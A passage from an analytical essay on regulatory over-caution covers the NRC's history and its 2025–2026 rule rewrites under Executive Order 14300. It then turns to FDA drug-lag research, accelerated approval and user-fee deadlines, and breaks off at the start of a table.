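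Other parts of the process had no visible benefit. The length of the construction-permit review, the number of amendments to the safety reports and the amount of paperwork filed by state governments were all unrelated to later incidents. A typical difference in state involvement between cases was associated with about 9 percent longer licensing. Reactors also improved once they were running. The typical one filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, so whatever operators and regulators did during those years mattered far more than the time spent on the original licence.

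Bernard Cohen described the hearings for the Shoreham plant on Long Island as a circus. An earlier study, Linda Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), examined hearings for plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Cases in which opponents raised accident safety still took about 11 months longer, while purely procedural objections had no measurable effect on timing. Linda Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the staff's own doubts about safety, and that streamlining might be dangerous. Because so few objections succeeded, a less favourable reading is that the agency spent nearly a year on objections it was going to reject. But if opponents tended to raise safety at the plants that most worried the staff, those reviews would have been slow anyway.

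### Too friendly to the industry

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which President Carter appointed under John Kemeny, faulted the NRC for almost the opposite of over-caution. It found that the agency retained some of the AEC's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. It also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it paid too little attention to those already running.

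According to the chapter on *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, officials could label a safety problem that affected many plants "generic" and license each plant without solving it. The damaged reactor had held its licence for 13 months with several safety issues still open. Applicants had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently, as happened in the accident. The commission also criticised the NRC's reluctance to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed, and found no sign that it had systematically considered improving older plants.

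This account can be reconciled with Cohen's ratchet because the two mostly concern different plants. A utility still building a reactor needed the NRC's approval, so it could hardly refuse a change. Once a plant had its licence, NRC staff would have had to force the utility to make expensive changes to a plant that was already operating. New requirements could therefore pile up on unfinished reactors while known problems remained at operating ones.

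The commission also thought the volume of regulations itself harmed safety, because it encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of thinking about safety as a whole. The inspectors' manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do. Regulators strictly reviewed equipment officially classed as safety-related but paid little attention to operator training.

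The NRC responded by placing two resident inspectors at every plant and punishing violations more often. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Plant operators complained as early as 1981 that the constant new orders and reports distracted them from running their reactors safely. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that the NRC's formal rules ensured safety, but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 percent reported retribution after refusing an NRC request. Utilities had paid for the study, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues.

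Longstreth and colleagues describe two audits in 1997 that criticised the NRC for opposite reasons. After a scandal over refuelling practices at the Millstone plant, the NRC had begun to enforce every rule strictly, and its inspector general objected that this drew attention to matters of little importance for safety. GAO found that the NRC had failed to make some operators correct known safety deficiencies and had tolerated declining performance at their plants.

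## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission under pressure: budget threats, bypass and rewritten rules

In the summer of 1998, Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee about nearly 20 years of failed attempts to reform the NRC and called regulatory uncertainty the industry's top business concern. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico threatened the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, with a budget cut of one-third unless the agency changed how it regulated.

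### A new way to rate plants

Domenici wanted regulation to be "performance-based" and "risk-informed". A performance-based rule specifies a result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. Risk-informed regulation relies on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers trace each chain of failures that could damage the reactor core and multiply the probabilities along it. Inspectors can then concentrate on the faults that add most to the total risk of core damage.

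Until then, NRC staff had assessed each plant periodically, largely by their own judgement. Social scientists the agency hired in 1982 had found these assessments subjective and the staff poorly trained to make them. In 2000 the NRC replaced them with the Reactor Oversight Process, which gives each fault a colour according to how much it raises the yearly chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections, and the NRC intervenes more as the colours worsen.

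Suppose an emergency pump is out of order for a month. If an event that needs the pump happens once in 100 years, and the backup fails one time in 100, the chance of core damage is one in 10,000 per year, or about one in 120,000 for that month, and the fault is rated white. If the backup fails only one time in 10,000, the chance for the month is about one in 12 million, and the fault is rated green. An inspector enforcing a simple rule against broken pumps would have treated the two plants alike.

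The industry praised the new system, and so did a former director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Such agreement is unusual for a change that the industry had demanded. But the system depends on good risk estimates, and congressional auditors had warned against relying on them alone because data on rare failures are limited. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been scoring well, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor, leaving only its thin inner lining.

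Jackson told Domenici that the NRC was already developing a risk-informed approach. This was true, since a 1995 policy statement had encouraged one, but the agency had also announced performance-based inspections in 1987 without satisfying the utilities. After the threat, the NRC suspended the old assessments, tested the new system at eight reactors and had it running within two years. The threat probably did more to speed up the change than to shape its content.

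Plants had already improved under the old oversight system. American reactors ran at just over 60 percent of capacity in the 1980s and had begun to exceed 90 percent by 2000, so most of the gain came before the new system could have had any effect.

### Two reform acts

Congress never made Domenici's cut. In the 2000s it gave the NRC more money because utilities were planning new plants. The agency's budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to over $1 billion in 2010, and by then utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Most of these plans then collapsed because the recession held down demand for power, shale gas made electricity cheap, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan revived fears about safety. From 2014 the NRC shrank again.

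Start-up companies with new kinds of reactor, many cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, were the next to put pressure on the NRC, which had written its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, told the Senate in 2016 that applying these rules to the new designs was like applying catalytic-converter specifications to electric cars. Under approval regulation, that mismatch could keep a new design off the market even if nobody at the agency was especially cautious.

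The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in early 2019, ordered the NRC to write a licensing path for any reactor technology. A 2018 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had predicted that such a rule would take several years and probably not speed up licensing. The rule did take several years. The NRC held more than 30 public meetings, and staff rewrote the draft after industry complained that it would not help. The final rule, known as Part 53, appeared on 30 March 2026, over seven years after the act but nearly two years before Congress's deadline. Early reviews were favourable, but it is too soon to say whether the rule will shorten licensing.

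The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, helped the NRC hire staff and lowered fees for applicants with advanced reactors. The NRC charges for reviews by the hour, so applicants pay more when a review takes longer. In 2025 the reduced rate was $148 an hour, less than half the full rate. A review that took 20,000 staff hours would cost about $3 million at the reduced rate and more than $5.9 million at the full rate.

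The ADVANCE Act also required the NRC to adopt a new mission statement under which it would not "unnecessarily limit" the safe use of nuclear energy. In the version it adopted in January 2025, the NRC says it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Congress was telling the NRC to count the benefit, B, in the threshold B/(B + H). The NRC can do this without becoming a promoter like the old Atomic Energy Commission, since a regulator can weigh what a reactor is worth without wanting every reactor built. But officials may find it hard to weigh benefits without becoming promoters when politicians judge them by how many permits they issue.

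### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. In it he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding Americans against the most remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. The point about other energy sources has some force, because air pollution from coal plants kills people every year.

The order set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, and backed its deadlines with caps on the fees the NRC can charge. It also required the agency to rewrite all its regulations, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The NRC had to reconsider its use of the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and ALARA, reduce its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum, cut staff outside reactor licensing, and create a faster path for designs that the Energy or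 Defense Department had already tested.

An earlier order, 14215, had placed the NRC and other independent agencies under White House review of their rules. Longstreth and colleagues of the Energy Innovation Reform Project, which supports nuclear power, point out that the NRC can therefore no longer publish draft rules and revise them in response to comments before making a formal proposal. Companies and the public now have only weeks to respond to a complicated rule after first seeing it. The early comments had also helped the agency avoid having to propose a rule twice.

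### What was final by the deadline

The table draws on the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) and later announcements. The dates for unfinished rules are the NRC's plans as of September.

| Rule | Proposed | Position on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53, for new reactor types | Before the order | Final since 30 March |
| Contested hearings | 3 March 2026 | Final, published 3 November |
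| Designs tested by the Energy or Defense Department | 2 April 2026 | Guidance in force, final rule being published separately |
| Safety advisory committee | Direct final rule | Published 17 November, due to take effect 1 February 2027 |
| Microreactors | 1 May 2026 | Planned for 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 7 July 2026 | Planned for 8 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 15 July 2026 | Planned for 17 February 2027 |
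| Reactor licensing and oversight | 16 July 2026 | Planned for 26 February 2027 |

The rules the NRC finished were mainly about its own procedures. Most of the rules that would change what reactor owners must do for safety were still proposals, and nearly all the proposals had missed the nine-month deadline. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, said in September that the work would continue "well into next year", as Murphy reported in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

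The NRC still moved fast by the standards of other agencies. The hearings rule took eight months from proposal to publication, while OSHA took an average of 39 months over the same stage. An agency can evidently write rules quickly when a president insists and most of its leaders agree. Part of the speed came from skipping steps. Morgan Lewis' *NRC issues final rule revising certain rules of practice* (2025) notes that the NRC issued the first rule under the order without public comment, using an exemption in the Administrative Procedure Act, although one of the changes appeared to affect the public interest. Much of that rule removed duplicated provisions. The proposed overhaul of reactor licensing is a more serious test, running to 553 pages according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The public had 46 days to comment on it.

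The hearings rule sorts disputes into three tracks. The NRC expects to complete the more complicated cases in roughly 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the agency dropped two of its proposals. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have required opponents to argue the merits of an objection before a ruling on whether they could raise it. Opponents of a plant therefore kept some rights that the original text would have taken away, which suggests that agencies can change their minds after issuing a proposal, even when they are in a hurry.

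The safety advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, dates from 1947. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours advanced reactors, interviewed regulators and committee members and concluded that the committee's reviews of ordinary water-cooled reactors were too long and generally not useful, but that its reviews of new designs were valuable. The new rule partly follows that distinction by concentrating the committee on "novel or noteworthy" issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee also loses its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.

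Those powers allowed the committee to raise a danger that nobody had asked it about. Removing them saves little money, since the NRC estimates that the whole rule will save less than $400,000 a year. The agency used a direct final rule, a short procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial, and will have to withdraw or reconsider the rule if it receives significant objections by 17 December.

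### The radiation proposal

The NRC's July proposal gives Trump only part of what he seemed to want on radiation. It keeps the linear no-threshold (LNT) model but replaces the open-ended duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) with a graded system for doses below the legal limit. The Energy Department had gone further in January, when it approved removing both LNT and ALARA from its own regulations.

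Experts disagree about whether and how to change the NRC's radiation rules. Scientists at the Idaho National Laboratory recommended in 2025 that the agency reconsider LNT, raise the yearly limit for workers, and stop applying ALARA to doses below the new limit. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, wants to wait for longer studies of people exposed to low doses. The Nuclear Energy Institute would keep ALARA at existing plants and remove it for new ones. Owners of existing plants have already paid for their equipment and procedures, so they have less to gain from a change.

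Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. If the average dose to 50,000 neighbours rose by a thousandth of a rem a year, together they would receive an extra 50 person-rem a year. If 2,000 person-rem causes one cancer, as Gofman and Tamplin's figures implied, there would be one extra cancer every 40 years. Under the value the NRC set in 1975, a plant had to spend up to $50,000 a year to prevent that extra dose. On these rough assumptions, neither the danger to neighbours nor the saving to the plant is large. Workers receive higher doses, so the change matters more to them.

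The proposal may be hard to defend in court. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions against LNT and called the model a sound basis for protecting the public. It can argue that the proposal is consistent with that decision because it keeps the model, even though it changes how the model is applied. But *State Farm* also requires the NRC to justify loosening the rules, and a judge may ask whether it has learned anything new about ALARA since 2021 or is relying only on the president's opinion.

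### Routes around the commission

The Energy and Defense Departments can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. The administration used this power for a pilot programme of new designs and set a target of three reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In February the Energy Department exempted such projects from detailed environmental review. The Army has a similar programme, Janus, and in October assessed a site at Fort Benning in Georgia for three one-megawatt reactors, each with about a thousandth of the output of a large commercial unit.

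Downs predicted that superiors in a hurry would go around a rigid bureau, and this is a clear example. The bypass is only partial, because a company that wants to sell a tested design commercially still needs an NRC licence, and neither the department's approval nor a successful test is enough to get one. The NRC's new rule does let the applicant reuse the analysis and test data.

That rule drew nearly 140 comments, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The conservative Heritage Foundation and two reactor start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported it. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. Opponents feared that military data might be classified, that the departments tolerate different risks, and that the route would avoid independent civilian oversight.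 The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed.

The quality of that review will depend on how much weight the staff give to a successful test. A test is good evidence of how pumps, fuel and controls behave, but any short period without an accident reveals little about the likelihood of rare accidents.

The departments that approve the reactors also want them built. People objected to the Atomic Energy Commission for the same reason. In 1956 its chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, before the safety review was complete. The advisory committee found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the commission granted the permit. Two of the reactor's fuel assemblies later melted. No radiation escaped, but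 the accident inspired an alarming book that the industry is still trying to refute. Longstreth and colleagues add that a start-up that will go bankrupt if its demonstration fails has a strong reason to take risks. Some politicians also worry about oversight. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote that would make the Energy Department disclose more about its reactor authorisations.

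Texas, Utah and a start-up called Last Energy sued the NRC in December 2024, five months before the executive order. They argued that Congress had never meant every reactor to need a federal licence. The Atomic Energy Act refers to facilities that matter for national security or could affect public health, and the plaintiffs claimed that the smallest reactors do neither. If a court agreed, states could decide whether to allow these reactors instead of the NRC. The argument also requires technical evidence that a particular small reactor cannot harm its neighbours.

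### Faster reviews

The NRC has become quicker. It completed its technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 percent under budget. In its own account of the first year under the order, the NRC (2026) also listed approval to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, licence renewals for 18 reactors, and a renewal review that took less than 12 months, its fastest ever. Review schedules for raising output at existing plants are 40 percent shorter, according to early figures.

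On 9 November 2026 the NRC granted a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors that the chemical company Dow and the start-up X-energy want to build in Texas. It was the third permit for an advanced reactor that year. Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project* quotes Nieh saying the agency had "delivered on the 18-month schedule".

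It is uncertain how much of this is due to the order. TerraPower applied more than a year before Trump signed it, and the workshops behind the faster reviews at existing plants began in 2024. Both TerraPower and X-energy applied before Part 53 or most of the other new rules existed. X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, credited the NRC, his own team, and six years of reforms by Congress. The NRC also still had most of its experienced staff and relatively few applications during these faster reviews.

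The 18-month figure for Long Mott also excludes preparation. X-energy and Dow say that talks with the NRC about the design began in 2018, so the whole process took about eight years. Pierce made the same objection to studies that time a rule only from its proposal. Early talks can help an applicant submit a complete file, but Longstreth and colleagues warn that understaffed agencies elsewhere have met short deadlines by delaying the start of the clock.

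The NRC has postponed at least one deadline. It had planned to finish reviewing the French company Orano's proposed uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee by 30 April 2027, but now expects to need until June. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reports that Orano had answered only about half of the agency's questions when it asked for more time. The staff had also found that the plant was less similar to an already reviewed design than they had expected. Orano therefore caused part of the delay, and the rest suggests that officials can still slow down when they find a technical problem.

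A faster permit does not guarantee that a reactor will be built. Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and the plant will need a separate operating licence before it can start in the early 2030s. A Dow executive said the company would judge the project on its competitiveness and whether Dow could afford the capital. Vogtle gave investors good reason to worry more about construction than about licensing.

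### Independence, staff and trust

Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. The White House also placed staff from its Department of Government Efficiency at the agency. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, said these actions could undermine public support for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security think tank, reported in September 2026 that the president's orders had compromised the agency's independence, partly because the NRC must now submit its rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this, saying that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, like other executive agencies, but still makes its own regulatory decisions.

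Nieh may be right about individual licences, since nobody has shown that the White House dictated one. But political pressure can weaken the commission's independence without direct orders. Officials may now worry about being blamed for a delay, rather than for an accident as they once did. A commissioner who knows that the president can dismiss colleagues has a reason to avoid an unpopular refusal, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that affected a vote.

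Staff are leaving the NRC at a higher rate than normal, and the White House's budget for 2027 would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. In 2024 the NRC expected applications for 25 small and advanced reactors by 2029. If those applications arrive while the staff shrinks, reviews may slow as they did in the late 1960s.

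The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published one of the harshest assessments. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to power AI and using talk of an AI arms race to justify it. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing and approve of many of the reforms, including the smaller role for the advisory committee. But they recommend targeted adjustments over sweeping change, because they fear that an accident or a political fight would turn the public against nuclear power and leave investors with rules that the next president reverses.

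That fear is reasonable. Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027 and plan aggressive oversight of the administration, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026). But they are not generally hostile to nuclear power. One of the House's nuclear fuel bills passed 397 to 2 in November, and Congress has also sent the president a broader permitting bill with some Democratic support. Under that bill, a court that found fault with an environmental review would generally have to leave the approval in force while the agency corrected the review. An objection like the one at Calvert Cliffs would be much less likely to stop construction.

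### What brought the override about

The events of 1998 fit fairly well with the theory that politicians override regulators who obstruct. The utilities had specific complaints, the agency's own inspector general confirmed some of them, and a senator used the budget to force a change. The 2019 act also fits, because Congress was responding to rules that plainly did not suit new reactor designs. In both cases politicians corrected the agency but left it independent.

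The 2025 order is harder to explain in this way. Politicians have heard complaints about over-caution since the industry began. In 1955, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that unnecessary regulation might kill nuclear power at birth. Such long-standing complaints cannot explain why the strongest intervention came in 2025, when the NRC was already getting faster. After Three Mile Island, when the NRC was adding requirements quickly, politicians mostly wanted it to be stricter.

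Demand for electricity explains the timing better. It was rising after years of little growth, partly because of data centres, and the administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. AI Now is right to stress this demand for 2025, but it doesn't explain the 2019 act, which preceded the AI boom. Presidential politics explains much of the rest. Trump also put other independent agencies under White House review and dismissed members of several, so the NRC would probably have lost some independence however it had treated reactors.

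The agency's reputation still affected what the order contained. Critics had singled out ALARA, the advisory committee and the slow hearings years earlier, and a president who wanted more reactors could adopt their list. It is impossible to know whether milder reforms would have been enough, because the NRC was still implementing the ADVANCE Act, then less than a year old, when Trump signed the order.

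## Drug approval at the FDA: delay, deaths and faster review

Patients have complained about slow regulators at least as loudly as reactor companies have. The FDA runs the best-known system of approval regulation, which some writers want to copy for AI. Economists have tried since the early 1970s to measure the harm caused by its caution.

Until 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on new drugs that did little and cost a lot. His bill might have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The old law had largely prevented this disaster in the United States because the FDA had used it to keep thalidomide off the market, although some doctors had given the drug to patients in loosely supervised tests.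 The disaster concerned safety, but Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The 1962 amendments also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

Critics soon complained of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new medicines later than Europeans or not at all. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first major attempt to measure the cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

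Peltzman, an economist, modeled how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when prescriptions and spending on doctors grow, and that each year they close part of the gap between the drugs they want and those they already have. Fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, the model implied that they closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than appeared. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall, 200 drugs over eight years, to the amendments.

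He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients beyond their price. Each year's new drugs provided about $52 million of this benefit annually before the amendments and $10 million afterwards. A loss of $42 million a year, continuing indefinitely, has a present value of $420 million at a 10 percent discount rate.

He had to subtract from this the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs would have dropped as doctors gained experience with them. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held an average of 8.3 percent of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He therefore thought the waste had been trivial, and put the net loss at $330–400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions. He warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude,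 and they leave out any gain in safety.

The estimate of waste is the weakest part of Peltzman's analysis. Sales would hold steady if the drugs worked, but also if doctors could not tell whether they did. Many patients recover without treatment, which is why researchers need controlled trials. The 1962 amendments also led the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 3,400 products and found roughly three in ten ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate excludes, but doctors who missed so many useless combinations are unlikely to have reliably spotted useless new ingredients.

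Another objection is that drug discovery was slowing anyway. The number of new drugs had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to changes in the market, but it rests on only 15 yearly observations. Scientists may already have made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide made companies everywhere more careful.

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the effect of the American law from the worldwide decline in new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 percent. Peltzman's model estimates that the law caused a 66 percent fall in 1966–71. By another estimate, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain during the 1960s and sixfold in the United States, which would mean the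 law halved the American figure. But American rules probably discouraged some British research, since British companies wanted to sell in America, and Britain introduced its own safety reviews in the 1960s. The law probably caused much of the American decline, but Peltzman was too confident in blaming it for all of it.

Developing drugs also became more expensive. The Cato Institute puts the cost of a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Peltzman estimated that the amendments roughly doubled research spending per drug during the 1960s, so the law may account for only part of the increase Cato reports.

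### What Britain had and America lacked

The pharmacologist William Wardell studied the drug lag by looking at particular medicines. His *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. An update by his research group, reported in Regulation's *Rx* (1979), found a ratio of three or four to one through early 1979.

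*The drug lag*, a follow-up study, found that the gap later narrowed, with 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in America for 1977–87. But the average delay stayed at 1.9 years in both halves of the decade from 1978 to 1987. Britain led by 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 3.2 years for heart drugs, but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections.

Having more drugs is not necessarily better. Britain had more new drugs and so suffered more toxicity from them, though it probably lost little from ineffective ones. To show that the delay caused deaths, critics had to name a drug and estimate how many people it would have saved. Econlib reports Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they took more dangerous sleeping pills during a five-year wait for the safer nitrazepam. Many deaths from the older pills were overdoses, some of them deliberate, so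 the estimate depends on how many patients would have switched and whether those who overdosed deliberately would have used another method.

The heart drug practolol gives reason to be wary of such estimates. Critics of the FDA claimed that it would have saved 10,000 American lives a year. It went on sale in Britain in 1970. Within five years, doctors there had found that it could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Other drugs of the same type proved safer and did prevent deaths after heart attacks, which supports the critics' complaint about the FDA's delay with the whole class. But no one in 1970 could have told from the early trials which of these drugs would cause such harm.

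### Why the agency waits

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, attributes the delay to the FDA's concern for its reputation, a theory he develops in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*. Doctors, companies, judges and Congress defer to the agency because they trust it to keep dangerous drugs off the market, and this trust gives it much of its power. If it approves a harmful drug, it has to withdraw the drug publicly and admit a mistake, whereas waiting lets it learn more and still approve the drug later. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s mainly complained that the FDA was slow to approve drugs, not that it rejected them.

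Suppose the FDA would have a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful drug if it decided today, but only a 3 percent chance if it waited six months for more data. If the agency would lose 100 units of reputation in the resulting scandal, waiting reduces its expected loss by 7 units. If it loses one unit a month from complaints about the delay, it would lose 6 units by waiting, so it waits. If patients organise and double that loss to 12 units, it decides now. The number of people the drug would help affects the decision only through the complaints they or others make.

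Carpenter's theory allows for haste as well as over-caution, unlike the simpler argument that officials always fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. In a 2002 paper he found that the FDA decided faster on drugs for diseases with well-funded patient groups and more press coverage. That fits the theory, although such diseases may also have been more urgent.

### AIDS and accelerated approval

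People with AIDS pressed the FDA over delay harder than any earlier group of patients. They were mostly young, they knew they were dying, and they learned enough about trials to argue with the officials who designed them. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested more than 170.

The FDA had quickly approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987. The review took less than four months because researchers had stopped the trial early, when 19 patients on placebo and only one on the drug had died. The protesters wanted access to other drugs before trials had finished, and they wanted trials that did not leave dying patients on placebo. The agency announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases in the same month as the protest.

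In 1992 the FDA formally adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as the number of immune cells in the blood, that researchers expect to predict longer life or better health. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs, this way after a 42-day review. American AIDS deaths fell by more than 40 percent the following year as patients began taking such drugs in combination. A two-year delay would have led to thousands more deaths.

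Surrogates can also mislead. In a large European trial of AZT in the early 1990s, people who started the drug before they had symptoms had more immune cells than those who waited, but lived no longer. A 2024 study by Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them.

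It can also take many years to remove a drug that fails. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the agency did not revoke approval until 2023. This weakens the claim that false approvals correct themselves. Injuries from a drug may attract attention, but doctors have trouble noticing that a harmless-looking drug does nothing.

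### User fees and deadlines

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines for its reviews. It now aims to decide on 90 percent of applications within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

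The legal standard for approval did not loosen to match the faster reviews, so a staff shortage had probably caused much of the earlier delay. But the fees and deadlines arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much the FDA would have sped up with the money alone. Unlike the budget threat that forced changes at the NRC in 1998, the law gave the agency money to meet the demand for faster work.

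Carpenter and two medical researchers reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to develop safety problems later. The FDA disputed the finding, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* describes the agency preparing a rebuttal. In 2012, using more years of data, Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines and that these drugs had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They linked the later problems to tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, drug reactions and deaths. Records of the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that reviewers under pressure had skimped on the last stages, when they discuss a drug's risks and settle the warnings on its label.

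An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them remain undecided as the deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing these drugs with ones decided at the same point in the review before Congress introduced deadlines. This only partly solves the problem, because a 12-month deadline brings forward decisions on difficult drugs that would otherwise have taken 16 months. The twelfth month will therefore contain more risky drugs than it used to, even if reviewers are just as careful. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 results in a published comment, *Time Enough for Safety*.

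Looking at all new drugs together avoids this problem. GAO found in 2002 that companies had withdrawn 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in 1985–92 for safety reasons, and 3.5 percent of those approved in 1993–2000. The difference is too small to blame on the deadlines, although the newer drugs had been on the market for less time. Withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs can change the result. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study, cites an American count of 16 withdrawals among 548 new drugs.

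Faster review may be worthwhile even if it causes harm. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the user-fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. Even if the law were responsible for all the harm from drugs that were approved under it and later withdrawn, the loss would be about 56,000 life-years. The result depends on how many life-years one credits to each new drug, but the margin is large. The 2008 deadline study, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, suggested getting most of the benefit with less risk by relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines", which the researchers thought would keep reviews just as efficient.

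### One threshold for every disease

None of this shows whether the FDA's standard of proof is right. The conventional threshold in clinical trials allows a useless drug to look effective by chance 2.5 percent of the time. Lowering that percentage lets through fewer useless drugs, but it also rejects more good ones unless the trial is larger.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked which approval threshold would do the least harm for each of 25 lethal diseases. They measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, a harm they put at 0.07 per patient, based on national data on injuries from medical treatment. Refusing an effective drug leaves patients with their disease. To measure a disease's severity, they added the deaths it causes in a year to the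 years people live with disability because of it, weighted by the degree of disability, and divided the total by the number of people who had or died of the disease.

Trials can also do harm, because participants may take a useless drug and each additional participant delays an effective one for everybody else. On the assumption that half of the drugs tested work, the model calculates the combination of trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

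| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
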